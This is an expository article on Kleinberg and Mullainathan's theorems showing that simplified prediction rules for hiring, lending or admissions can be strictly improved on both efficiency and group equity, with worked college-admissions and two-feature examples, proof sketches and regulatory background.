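# Kleinberg and Mullainathan on how simple prediction rules can lose both accuracy and fairness

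## Three things asked of a prediction rule

A prediction rule is a procedure that turns the recorded facts about an applicant into a score. Employers, lenders, universities and courts use such rules when deciding whom to hire, lend to, admit or release on bail. The institution typically scores all the applicants, ranks them, and accepts from the top until the places run out. A person or committee usually makes the final decision, but it depends on a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. Institutions increasingly get that forecast from an algorithm.

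In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Sendhil Mullainathan, of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, proved two theorems about simplifying a rule of this kind. Under the paper's definitions, a simple rule loses both accuracy and fairness, whereas many people had assumed that it loses some accuracy but gains some fairness.

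### Accuracy, fairness and interpretability

A rule is accurate to the extent that the applicants it ranks highly really are the better ones, such as employees who do the job well or borrowers who repay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "productivity" to mean whatever quality the institution wants, and they judge a rule's accuracy by the average productivity of the people it accepts. Regulators also ask for accuracy but are less specific about how to measure it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare that level in the instructions for use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that software that rates a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The duty does not yet apply, because a recent amendment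 moved the start for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Fairness has many competing definitions. The most relevant one here concerns how places are divided between groups, and in particular how many go to a group that starts out at a disadvantage. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a similar measurement. An employer who screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates the fraction of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects (or scores highly), and then the "impact ratio", which compares each group's rate with that of the most favored group. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law does not require the employer to act on them, although the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply (NYC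 Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a rule works, or why it gave a particular result. A customer in Austria asked for an explanation after a mobile phone company refused them a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated them too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that a person could understand and use to challenge the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that providing the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

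A company can try to meet a demand like that in two ways. It can keep a complex rule and attach a separate explanation to each result, or choose a rule simple enough to follow, such as one that uses only a few facts or a short decision tree that sorts applicants with a handful of yes-or-no questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems are about the second way.

### Why the demands can pull against each other

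Research on prediction rules commonly describes two trade-offs, one between accuracy and fairness and the other between accuracy and interpretability. Economists and statisticians were discussing both in the 1990s, before the current interest in AI. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, shows that they have the same cause.

Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of all the rules that an institution could use, and $L(h)$ for the error of a rule $h$. Someone now imposes a condition: the rule must accept equal proportions of two groups, or it must use no more than five facts. The rules that meet the condition form a smaller set, $\mathcal{H}_C$, inside the first. Then

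$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_C} L(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h).$$

The best rule that meets the condition can at most match the accuracy of the best rule overall, just as the tallest person in one half of a room cannot be taller than the tallest person in the whole room. This holds for any condition, so requiring either fairness or interpretability cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy.

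Bail is the standard example for fairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated the court's task as protecting the public as well as possible subject to a fairness condition. Without that condition, the best policy is to detain every defendant above a single level of risk. Several popular definitions of fairness instead require the court to set different levels for different races. The court then releases some defendants who are more likely to offend than others it detains, which reduces public safety.

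Making a rule interpretable can reduce its accuracy by discarding information. A rule that ignores a fact must give the same score to two people who differ only in that fact, even when the fact matters. Other restrictions on a rule's form have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. An interpretable model, which fits a separate curve to each fact and adds the results, scored 0.900.

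That is a real cost but a small one, and the inequality leaves room for no cost at all. Fazelpour points out that many different rules often come within a hair of the best available accuracy while differing a good deal in how fair or how readable they are. If one of these near-best rules meets the condition, the institution can have it almost for free. How often this happens is an empirical matter, and the answers vary a lot. In one of the tests in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a fairness constraint removed about 96% of the gap between groups in the rate of favorable decisions, whichever of three models the researchers applied it to. It lowered the accuracy of one model by 16 percentage points and that of another by a single point. (Part of the loss came from a change in what the models were optimizing.)

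In another test from the same work, accuracy went up slightly under the constraint. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the best possible rules, because a trained model is rarely the best possible. The inequality also takes the data as given. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which deals with property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had. Interpretability is the subject of a similar dispute. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes one camp that expects simpler models to do worse and another that accepts the theory but seldom sees the trade-off in practice. So it seems best to read the two trade-offs as limits on what is attainable, not as estimates of how much accuracy will be lost under a given condition.

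### What simplicity was supposed to buy

A common argument for accepting a less accurate but interpretable rule is that interpretability makes decisions fairer. Inspectors can check a readable rule for bias more easily, and people can contest a decision they understand. Fazelpour quotes a 2021 article by Babic and colleagues that calls the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness", meaning fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same link between interpretability and fairness in European data protection law, where the right to an explanation makes interpretable decisions part of fair treatment.

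If this is right, a simple rule is a reasonable compromise. It ranks people a little less accurately but treats them a little better, and how simple the rule should be depends on how much one values accuracy and better treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan dispute this for one kind of fairness, the share of places that goes to the disadvantaged group. They do not deny that an interpretable rule may help in other ways.

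### The college that stops reading essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that simplifies admissions by no longer reading applicants' essays, which causes two problems. First, disadvantaged students who write excellent essays can no longer show that skill. Second, if fewer disadvantaged students write strong essays because their schools had less money, an applicant's background becomes a clue to the quality of the unread essay.

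A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that 100 applicants have identical grades, 50 from an advantaged group, A, and 50 from a disadvantaged group, D. Thirty applicants in group A and 15 in group D have written strong essays. In both groups, strong writers have a productivity of 100 and weak writers 80. The college has 40 places for these applicants and draws lots among people with equal scores. The table gives the average results to expect from four rules.

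| Rule | Average productivity of those accepted | Places for group D (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Read every essay | 100 | 13 |
| Read no essays, ignore group | 89 | 20 |
| Read no essays, use group | 92 | 0 |
| Read only group D's essays | 92 | 25 |

When the college reads every essay, a strong writer from group D has a 40 in 45 chance of getting a place. When it reads none, all 100 applicants look alike and get the same score of 89, so that student's chance falls to 40 in 100.

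Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem implies that some more complex rule must beat the essay-free rule on both accuracy and fairness. The last row of the table gives an example. The college reads the essays from group D, accepts the 15 strong writers, and fills the other 25 places by lottery from everyone who is left. Average productivity rises from 89 to about 92, and group D's places increase from 20 to about 25. The theorem covers every rule that is simple in the paper's sense, which roughly means that the rule leaves out some of the facts and so groups together people whom the full record would distinguish. For each such rule, there is another that is at least as accurate and as fair for any number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number of places.

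With these numbers, going back to reading everybody's essay would greatly improve accuracy but would leave group D with 13 places, fewer than under the essay-free rule, because most of the strong writers are in group A. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but that rule need not be the fully informed one. Reading only one group's essays may strike some readers as an odd sort of fairness, but it counts as an improvement here because fairness is measured only by group D's share of the places.

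The second theorem concerns a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy. If the college reads every essay, it has no reason to consider an applicant's group, because two strong writers are equally good prospects wherever they come from. If it doesn't read the essays, group membership helps it predict productivity. Average productivity is 92 in group A and 86 in group D, so the college can improve its intake by putting everyone from group A first. In the third row of the table, accuracy rises by three points and group D gets no places. The college has this incentive to use group membership even if it doesn't dislike group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the same incentive arises for every simple rule that ignores group membership, provided that the full record would have made group membership irrelevant and that the disadvantaged group has fewer of the records that go with high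 productivity.

### A theorem and its publication

Kleinberg and Mullainathan first posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2018, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued a version as a working paper in May 2019. The paper appeared the following month at EC, a conference on economics and computation, in Phoenix, Arizona. The proceedings contain only a two-page abstract, so the proofs are in the longer version. The paper appeared again in June 2021 as an invited paper at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, according to the bibliography dblp (2021).

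Kleinberg and Mullainathan define simplicity, accuracy, fairness and disadvantage mathematically, and they prove that the two conclusions follow from these definitions. The college only illustrates the argument, since they did not train a model or follow real applicants through an admissions process. An experiment could show that a real rule or group of applicants does not fit the definitions, but it could not refute the theorems.

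## What the model means by simple, accurate and fair

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, each applicant has $k$ recorded features, such as good grades or a strong essay. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), so an applicant's record is a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ of ones and zeros. Each applicant also belongs to group A or group D, as in the essay example.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan write $f$ for productivity and restrict what it can depend on. Two applicants with the same features are equally productive even if they come from different groups:

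$$f(x, A) = f(x, D) = f(x).$$

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal restates the framework for yes-or-no outcomes, such as repaying a loan, and explains the assumption that, given enough informative features about a person, their group makes no difference to how they perform. This assumption isolates the effect of simplifying. If group membership helped to predict productivity even with a full record, an institution would have a reason to use it from the start, and it would be hard to tell how much of any later harm came from simplifying. The assumption is strong because the record must contain every relevant fact on which the groups differ.

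A row is the set of applicants who share the same features and the same group. $\mu(x, A)$ and $\mu(x, D)$ are the fractions of all applicants who have features $x$ and belong to groups A and D, respectively. With $k$ features there are $2^{k+1}$ rows. Every row has someone in it, so some members of group D have the best possible record.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two features and eight rows. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group D. An applicant with both features has a productivity of 1, and everyone else has a productivity of 0 or barely above it. In group A, each applicant has the first feature with probability $p_1$ and, independently, the second with probability $p_2$. In group D, these probabilities are $1 - p_1$ and $1 - p_2$. In the table, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.8$.

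| First feature | Second feature | Productivity | Share of all applicants: group A | Share of all applicants: group D | Ratio of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 36 |
| Yes | No | Just above 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| No | Yes | Slightly lower, still above 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

These round numbers produce some exact ties. For example, the top row of group A and the bottom row of group D together have an average productivity of 0.5, and so do the top row of group D and the bottom row of group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan exclude such ties from their theorems by assuming that no two sets of rows have the same average by coincidence, apart from the built-in equality between the groups. A tiny change to the numbers, such as making the second feature very slightly rarer in group D, satisfies this assumption. The assumption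 also excludes features that productivity doesn't depend on, because dropping one would simplify the rule without losing anything.

### The disadvantage condition

The last column of the table falls at every step down in productivity. That is what the model means by disadvantage. Formally, write $\rho(x) = \mu(x,A)/\mu(x,D)$ for the ratio in that column. For any two records $x$ and $x'$, the condition is

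$$\rho(x) > \rho(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad f(x) > f(x').$$

In the example, the ratio falls from 36 to 2.25 to 0.44 to 0.03, so the condition holds. The college applicants in the essay example also satisfy it, because group A has twice as many strong writers as group D but fewer weak writers (20 compared with 35).

The theorems require a stronger condition than lower average productivity, which is perhaps the more natural definition of disadvantage. The disadvantaged group's average is also lower here (about 0.02, against 0.72), but that alone is not enough. The reason for the stronger condition comes from the economics of information. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) called one piece of news about an unknown quantity "more favorable" than another if it leads to a better distribution of beliefs whatever the decision-maker believed beforehand, unless they were already certain.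 "Better" here means that the chance of exceeding any given level is never lower and is sometimes higher. He proved that one piece of news is more favorable than another exactly when a ratio of likelihoods rises with the quantity.

In the college's case the unknown quantity is an applicant's productivity, and the news is the applicant's group. Rearranging the disadvantage condition gives

$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x',A)} > \frac{\mu(x,D)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

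The left side is the odds that a member of group A has the more productive record $x$ rather than the less productive $x'$, and the right side is the same odds for group D. For the top two lines of the table, for example, the odds are 4 to 1 for group A and 1 to 4 for group D. Milgrom's result then implies that learning an applicant belongs to group A is better news than learning they belong to group D, whatever the institution already knows, unless that knowledge settles the applicant's productivity.

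The phrase "whatever the institution already knows" matters because a simplified rule uses part of the record and discards the rest. A gap between the overall averages shows which group does better when the institution knows nothing, but not necessarily which does better among, say, applicants with good grades. Under the disadvantage condition, the same group does better in every such subset. Agarwal calls the condition "quite restrictive", which seems right, since a single reversal anywhere in the table would violate it.

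### Cells and their scores

A prediction rule in this model divides the applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score. The score is the cell's true average productivity. If a cell $C$ consists of whole rows, then

$$\theta(C) = \frac{\sum_{\text{rows in } C} \mu \, f}{\sum_{\text{rows in } C} \mu}.$$

So the designer of a rule chooses only the cells, which then determine the scores. The designer cannot add ten points to the score of every applicant from group D, or lower the scores of people they dislike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan impose this "truth-telling" constraint because they want to study rules as predictions. An institution may well adjust a prediction afterwards, but that is a separate decision. The constraint also means that any gain or loss in the theorems comes from how the rule groups people.

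The designer can split a row between cells at random, for instance by sending each applicant in it to one cell with probability 0.1 and to another with probability 0.9. Each cell's score is still its average, counting only the part of each row that the cell contains. Splitting a row treats identical applicants differently, much as an institution does when it draws lots. Simple rules never split a row, but the rules that replace them in the first theorem may, and in the general version of that theorem they sometimes must.

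### Which rules count as simple

Any cell that mixes people of different productivity loses information, but not every such cell is simple in the ordinary sense. For example, a cell could hold the applicants with both features and those with neither, but leave out those with only one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore require each cell to fix the values of some features and leave the rest open, as "has the first feature" does. They call such a cell a cube. A cube can also fix group membership.

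A rule is simple, then, if it puts each row entirely in one cell, all its cells have this shape, and at least one cell contains people of different productivity. Without the last requirement, the full record would count as a simple rule, because its cells also have this shape, with every feature fixed.

Two common ways of making a rule readable produce cells of this shape, and one is to drop features. If a college uses grades and ignores essays, two applicants share a cell exactly when their grades match, however much their essays differ.

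The other is a short decision tree. Suppose the tree first tests for the first feature, stops if the answer is no, and tests for the second feature if the answer is yes. Its three endpoints, or leaves, hold applicants with both features, those with only the first, and those without the first. Each leaf fixes the features tested on the way to it and leaves the others open, so different leaves can fix different features. The tree must stop early on at least one path. If it tests every feature on every path, no leaf mixes people of different productivity and the rule is not simple.

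This agrees fairly well with how researchers describe decision trees today. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) describes a tree as dividing the space of possible observations into rectangular regions, which is the same idea in geometric terms. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes a tree as interpretable when its designer limits the number of features and the tree's size (its depth and number of nodes). Both limits tend to leave more features unspecified in each leaf. The match isn't complete, because some trees fit a separate regression in each leaf (*Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*). Such a tree can give different scores to two people in the same leaf, so its leaves are not cells in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense.

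The definition covers some rules that no decision tree can produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan divide the eight rows of a two-feature table into five cells:

- members of group D with both features
- members of group A with the second feature
- members of group D without the first feature
- members of either group with the first feature but not the second
- members of group A with neither feature

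Each cell fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others open, so the rule is simple. But a decision tree can't produce these cells, because it has to start with one test that applies to everyone, and each of the three possible tests (first feature, second feature, group) would split a cell in two.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also defend the definition on psychological grounds. People tend to think in categories that specify some things and leave others open. "Red cars", for example, specifies the color and the kind of object but not the age or the manufacturer. The category "things that are red or are cars" is just as easy to write in logic but harder to think with. This supports the definition as an account of what people find simple, but other definitions may be reasonable too. A points system that adds up weighted features is also easy to follow, but it falls outside the definition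 because it can give every record a different score.

The first theorem also holds for a wider class of "graded" rules, which can use any finite list of possible records instead of yes-or-no features. In each cell of a graded rule, either all members belong to one group, or every record that occurs in one group also occurs in the other.

### A rule that uses only the first feature

The simplest useful rule for the two-feature example has two cells. It keeps the first feature and drops the second feature and the group.

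| Cell | Share of all applicants | Average productivity | Share of the cell in group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature present | 0.50 | 0.74 | 10% |
| First feature absent | 0.50 | Almost 0 | 90% |

The top cell contains four rows, with shares of 0.36 and 0.09 from group A and 0.01 and 0.04 from group D. Only applicants with both features add noticeably to the total productivity, so the cell's average productivity is $(0.36 + 0.01)/0.50 = 0.74$. Group D's share of the cell is $(0.01 + 0.04)/0.50 = 0.10$. About three-quarters of the applicants in the cell have a productivity of 1 and the rest are close to 0, but the rule does not distinguish between them.

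This rule is also group-blind, meaning that it puts any two applicants who differ only in their group into the same cell. Simple rules need not be group-blind, since a rule can drop the second feature but keep the group. A group-blind rule is not simple if one of its cells combines all the applicants with both features and all those with neither. The first theorem concerns simple rules, and the second concerns group-blind rules that mix people of different productivity.

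The model allows rules that use group membership, although the law often forbids employers and lenders to do so. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give three reasons for this choice. First, group membership adds no accuracy when a rule uses the full record, and in their constructions its main use is to repair harm that simplification has done to group D. Second, in many applications the group is something an institution may lawfully consider, such as coming from a poor area. Third, where the law does forbid using the group, lawmakers can judge what is lost under the ban only by comparing outcomes with and without it.

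### Efficiency and equity

The institution admits a fraction $r$ of all applicants, called the admission rate, starting with the highest-scoring cell. If the places run out partway through a cell, it picks at random within that cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define efficiency, $V(r)$, as the average productivity of the people admitted, and equity, $W(r)$, as the fraction of them who belong to group D.

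To calculate both, let $v(t)$ be the score of the cell that the institution has reached after admitting a fraction $t$ of all applicants, and let $w(t)$ be group D's share of that cell. Then

$$V(r) = \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r v(t)\,dt, \qquad W(r) = \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r w(t)\,dt.$$

Under the one-feature rule, efficiency is 0.74 and equity is 10% at every admission rate up to one half, because all those admitted come from the top cell. Beyond that point the institution draws on the bottom cell, so efficiency falls and equity rises:

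$$V(r) \approx \frac{0.37}{r}, \qquad W(r) = \frac{0.05 + 0.9\,(r - 0.5)}{r}.$$

As the institution admits more people, efficiency never rises, because the institution admits the best cells first. Equity can rise or fall, depending on who is in the next cell.

Efficiency is a sensible measure of accuracy for an institution with limited places, because errors in ranking two applicants don't matter if it would have admitted both or rejected both. Equity is a more contentious measure of fairness. It sets no target, so a larger share of places for group D always counts as an improvement, even above the group's share of the population. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume only that society likes or is indifferent to higher values of each measure. They take no position on how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

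### When one rule beats another

Because the model sets no exchange rate between efficiency and equity, it needs a way of comparing rules that doesn't depend on one. Rule $h$ strictly improves on rule $g$ if

$$V_h(r) \ge V_g(r) \quad \text{and} \quad W_h(r) \ge W_g(r) \quad \text{for every } r,$$

and if there is at least one admission rate at which $h$ is strictly better on both measures. Anyone who cares about either measure, or about any mixture of the two, then has no reason on those grounds to keep $g$. Nor does it matter how many places the institution has, since $h$ is never worse.

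Comparing the one-feature rule with a group-blind rule that uses the full record shows that this standard is demanding. The figures do not account for the productivities just above 0.

| Admission rate | One feature: efficiency | One feature: equity | Full record: efficiency | Full record: equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 10% | 1.00 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 10% | 0.74 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 37% | 0.49 | 34% |
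| 1.00 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.37 | 50% |

If there are places for 37% of the applicants, a rule that uses the full record admits exactly those with both features, and only one in 37 of them comes from group D. The one-feature rule admits less productive people but more than three times as many from group D, so neither rule strictly improves on the other. A third rule beats the one-feature rule on both accuracy and fairness, but someone who looked only at this table could reasonably conclude that a simple rule trades accuracy for fairness.

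Even an obvious gain in equity does not count as a strict improvement if efficiency stays the same. Suppose that an institution uses the full record but, among applicants of equal productivity, admits members of group D first. If it has places for 1% of applicants, group D's share of those admitted rises from about 3% to 100%. Efficiency is unchanged at every admission rate, so someone who cares only about efficiency has no reason to switch. No rule can strictly improve on one that never mixes people of different productivity, because such a rule already achieves the highest possible efficiency at every admission rate.

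## Why every simple rule can be beaten on both counts

Kleinberg and Mullainathan chose strict improvement as their standard because it is hard to meet. Their first theorem states that, under the assumptions of the model, including the disadvantage condition, for every simple or graded rule $g$ there is another rule $h$ that strictly improves on it. The proof builds $h$ from $g$ by moving a few people to a different place in the queue. Which people to move depends on who shares a cell with whom.

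### One cell for everyone

The simplest rule gives everybody the same score, so the institution chooses entirely at random. In the two-feature example, that score is 0.37, the average productivity of all applicants. Efficiency is 0.37 and equity is 50% at every admission rate.

A rule that gives the D-members with both features their own cell beats this one. They are 1% of all applicants and their productivity is 1, so the institution admits them first. The other 99% now have a score of about 0.364. If there are places for 10% of applicants, the institution admits the 1% and fills the remaining places at random from the others. Efficiency rises from 0.37 to about 0.43, and equity rises from 50% to about 55%. The advantage shrinks as the institution admits more people, and reaches zero only when everyone is admitted.

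This works because the people at the front are more productive than average and all belong to group D. Such people always exist in the model, since productivity varies and every record occurs in both groups.

### Cells that hold both groups

Most simple rules have several cells, so people who leave one have to be ranked among the others, and their departure changes the score of the cell they left.

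Let $C$ be a cell that contains both groups and mixes people of different productivity. Because the rule is simple, such a cell leaves group membership open, so it contains the same records for A-members as for D-members. Let $x$ be the most productive of those records. Its productivity $f(x)$ is higher than the cell's score, which is an average that includes less productive people. Now move some of the D-members with record $x$, a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of all applicants, into a new cell. The new cell's score is $f(x)$, so it ranks ahead of $C$ and perhaps ahead of other cells.

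The sliver has to be small because removing it slightly lowers the score of the rest of $C$. If that score fell below the next cell's, the two cells would swap places, and group D could lose if the cell moving up had few D-members. The model rules out coincidental ties, so there is always a gap between the scores of $C$ and the next cell, and removing a small enough sliver doesn't change their order.

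We can compare the two rules by the total productivity of the people admitted and the total number of them who belong to group D. Both rules admit the same number of people, so whichever has the higher total has the higher average. If the places run out before the sliver's new position, or after the end of $C$, the totals are the same under both rules. If they run out in between, the new rule has admitted people from the sliver in place of an equal number from further down the queue. Everyone in the sliver belongs to group D, and the people they replace are less productive on average, so neither total can fall.

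Both totals strictly rise while the institution is filling places from $C$ itself. Suppose that $C$ contains a fraction $m$ of all applicants, and that the old rule has admitted a fraction $t$ from it, with $t$ at least as large as the sliver. Once $C$ is used up, the two rules have admitted the same people, so any difference before that point must come from those who are still waiting. Under either rule a fraction $m - t$ is still waiting. Under the old rule these people have the average productivity of the whole cell, $\theta(C)$. Under the new rule they have the average of the remainder, $\theta(C')$, which is lower. The new rule is therefore ahead in total productivity by

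$$(m - t)\,\big(\theta(C) - \theta(C')\big) > 0.$$

The same calculation works for the number of D-members if we replace the score with group D's share of each cell. Removing the sliver from its cell also lowers that share, because the sliver contains only D-members.

For simple rules, this deals with every mixed cell that contains both groups. Graded rules need another step because their cells can include some records only for A-members, so the best record in a cell may have no D-members to promote. In that case, the proof uses the cell's least productive record instead. Some A-members must have this record, because every record that the cell includes for group D it also includes for group A. Moving a small fraction of those A-members down the queue raises both the average productivity of the people who remain in the cell and group D's share of them.

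Neither move relies on the disadvantage condition, so Agarwal can use the same sliver argument to prove a version of the theorem for group-blind rules without assuming that either group is worse off. He also measures fairness differently, by adding up a rule's mistakes and penalizing the rejection of a good D-member or the acceptance of a bad A-member at least as heavily as the opposite mistakes. The sliver improves that measure too, so the result for group-blind rules doesn't depend on counting group D's places.

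### Cells that hold only one group

The harder case is a rule that uses group membership so that no mixed cell contains both groups. For example, the college that reads no essays and puts group A first has two cells: group A, with a score of 92, and group D, with a score of 86.

Promoting the best people from an all-D cell still improves accuracy, but it doesn't help group D if those people overtake only other D-members. The proof therefore requires a place in the ranking where D-members can overtake A-members. Such a place exists by a lemma: under any rule of this kind, there is at least one record $x$ for which A-members get a strictly higher score than D-members with exactly the same features.

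Call those two scores $a$ and $d$, with $a > d$. What to do next depends on the true productivity of people with record $x$:

- If $f(x)$ is at least $a$, the rule underrates the D-members. Move a sliver of them up, past the A-members' cell.
- If $f(x)$ is at most $d$, the rule overrates the A-members. Move a sliver of them down, past the D-members' cell.
- If $f(x)$ lies between $a$ and $d$, the rule makes both mistakes. Take equal slivers from the two groups and put them together in a new cell with the score $f(x)$. Moving only one of the slivers might not be enough, because it could stop before it passed anyone from the other group.

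In the college example, strong writers score 92 if they are from group A and 86 if they are from group D, although their true productivity is 100 in both groups. The strong writers from group D should therefore move up the ranking, and the college can move all 15 of them without changing the order of the other cells. With 40 places, it then admits those 15 and picks 25 at random from group A. The average productivity of those admitted rises from 92 to 95, and group D gets 15 places instead of none.

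The lemma may look obvious from this example, where each group has a single cell. It is less obvious when a rule divides the two groups up differently. Consider a short decision tree that tests for group first, and then looks at the second feature for A-members but the first feature for D-members. With the numbers from the two-feature example, it produces these scores:

| Record | Share of group D | Score of D-members | D-members' average under group A's cells | Score of A-members |
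|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First only | 8% | 0.2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Second only | 18% | Almost 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 72% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

D-members with only the first feature do better here than A-members with the same record, so the rule doesn't disadvantage group D in every case, but the lemma requires only that it do so in at least one.

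The proof depends on the fourth column. To get it, sort the D-members into the cells that the rule uses for group A, and give each of them the average productivity of the D-members who land in the same cell. Write $s(x)$ for the real score of D-members with record $x$, $t(x)$ for this borrowed score, and $\delta(x)$ for the fraction of group D with that record. Averaged over the whole group, both sets of scores come to group D's true average, which is 0.02 here. Therefore

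$$\sum_x \delta(x)\,\big(s(x) - t(x)\big) = 0.$$

The real score can't be higher than the borrowed one for every record, or the sum would be positive. So at least one record has $s(x) \le t(x)$. In the table, "second only" is such a record, with a real score of almost 0 and a borrowed score of 0.1.

The next step compares the borrowed score with the A-members' score. Both are averages over the same set of records, but one is taken over D-members and the other over A-members. Under the disadvantage condition, group A's average is higher for any set $S$ of two or more records. To see why, recall that $\rho(x)$ is the ratio of A-members to D-members with record $x$. Weighting each record's D-members by $\rho(x)$ turns group D's mix of records into group A's. The difference between the two averages is then

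$$\bar f_A(S) - \bar f_D(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_D(\rho, f)}{E_D[\rho]},$$

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the D-members in $S$. The disadvantage condition makes $\rho$ and $f$ rise together, so the covariance is positive. For the "second only" record, the D-members' real score (almost 0) is no higher than their borrowed score (0.1), which is lower than the A-members' score (0.9). That is the record the lemma promised.

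There is one complication. If group A's cell contains only the record $x$, the borrowed score and the A-members' score are both equal to $f(x)$, and the last step gives a tie. Kleinberg and Mullainathan get round this by splitting the sum in two. One part covers the records that have a group A cell to themselves, and the other covers the rest. If any term in the first part is negative, D-members with that record have a real score strictly below $f(x)$, and the A-members' score is $f(x)$. Otherwise the first part is zero or more, so the second part is zero or less. Some record in the second part then has $s(x) \le t(x)$, and the argument above applies to it. (If every group A cell contains a single record, A-members all get their true productivity as a score. Some D-members must then share a mixed cell, and the best of them get less than they deserve.)

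A lower overall average for group D is not enough for this proof, because the groups could still compare differently inside the cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a set of applicants in which group A has the higher overall average, at about 0.18 against 0.17. Yet group D has the higher average both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within subgroups. A rule that uses the first feature and the group then ranks every D-member above A-members with the same record. No record is of the kind the lemma requires, and no rule strictly improves on this one.

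### Why a row must sometimes be split

The proof moves slivers, so it separates people with identical records. Moving a whole row each time would be tidier, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this does not always work, although it does in many cases, as it did for the college.

Their example uses the two-feature population again. Suppose that someone with only the first feature has a productivity of 0.001. A graded rule ranks the applicants as follows:

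1. A-members with both features (36% of applicants, score 1)
2. D-members with both features, with only the second, or with neither (46%, score about 0.022)
3. D-members with only the first feature (4%, score 0.001)
4. the remaining A-members, in three separate cells (14%, scores of 0.001 or less)

The D-members with both features are as productive as anyone, but the rule ranks them lower, in the second cell. If the institution moves all of them to the front, the others in that cell have a score well below 0.001, and most of the remaining A-members move ahead of them. With places for 86% of applicants, group D's share of those admitted falls from 58% to 43%, so the change isn't an improvement under the paper's definition.

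Suppose instead that the institution picks nine-tenths of them at random and moves only those. The remaining tenth keeps the second cell's score at about 0.002, which is just high enough for the cell to hold its place. If the institution admits 36.5% of applicants, efficiency rises from 0.987 to 1 and equity from 1.4% to 2.5%, and neither measure falls at any other admission rate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no rule that keeps each row whole can strictly improve on the original. The drawback of splitting a row is that two D-members with the same perfect record can receive scores of 1 and 0.002 purely by chance.

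### Three rules for the same applicants

Improving the one-feature rule from the previous section requires no splitting. That rule's top cell holds everyone with the first feature. The improved rule takes the D-members with both features out of this cell and ranks them first. The others in the cell rank next, with a score of about 0.735.

The table compares these two rules with the fully accurate one, which uses both features and ignores group. Each entry gives efficiency first, then equity.

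| Admission rate | One feature | Improved rule | Fully accurate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74, 10% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.74, 10% | 0.76, 17.3% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.74, 10% | 0.745, 11.8% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.37 | 0.74, 10% | 0.742, 10.6% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% |

The improved rule beats the one-feature rule on both measures at every admission rate below one half, and the two are identical at rates of one half and above. The fully accurate rule still has lower equity than the one-feature rule, even when D-members get priority over equally productive A-members. That priority raises equity when places are very scarce, but equity is still below 10% at admission rates between 0.10 and 0.40 because so few D-members have both features.

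Both features favor group A, so an institution that uses only one of them loses some accuracy but admits more members of group D than it would with both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that this seems to support the belief that simple rules are fairer. But they object to comparing the simple rule with the fully accurate one, because a rule with just one more cell than the simple rule is more accurate and admits more members of group D, though it has to use group membership to do so.

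A more complex rule is not necessarily fairer. Suppose the institution takes the A-members with both features out of the top cell, instead of the D-members. This rule also has three cells, and at an admission rate of 0.25 its efficiency is 1 and its equity is zero. An institution that considers only accuracy when it makes its rule more complex could easily choose this rule, and nothing in the theorem would lead it to the better one.

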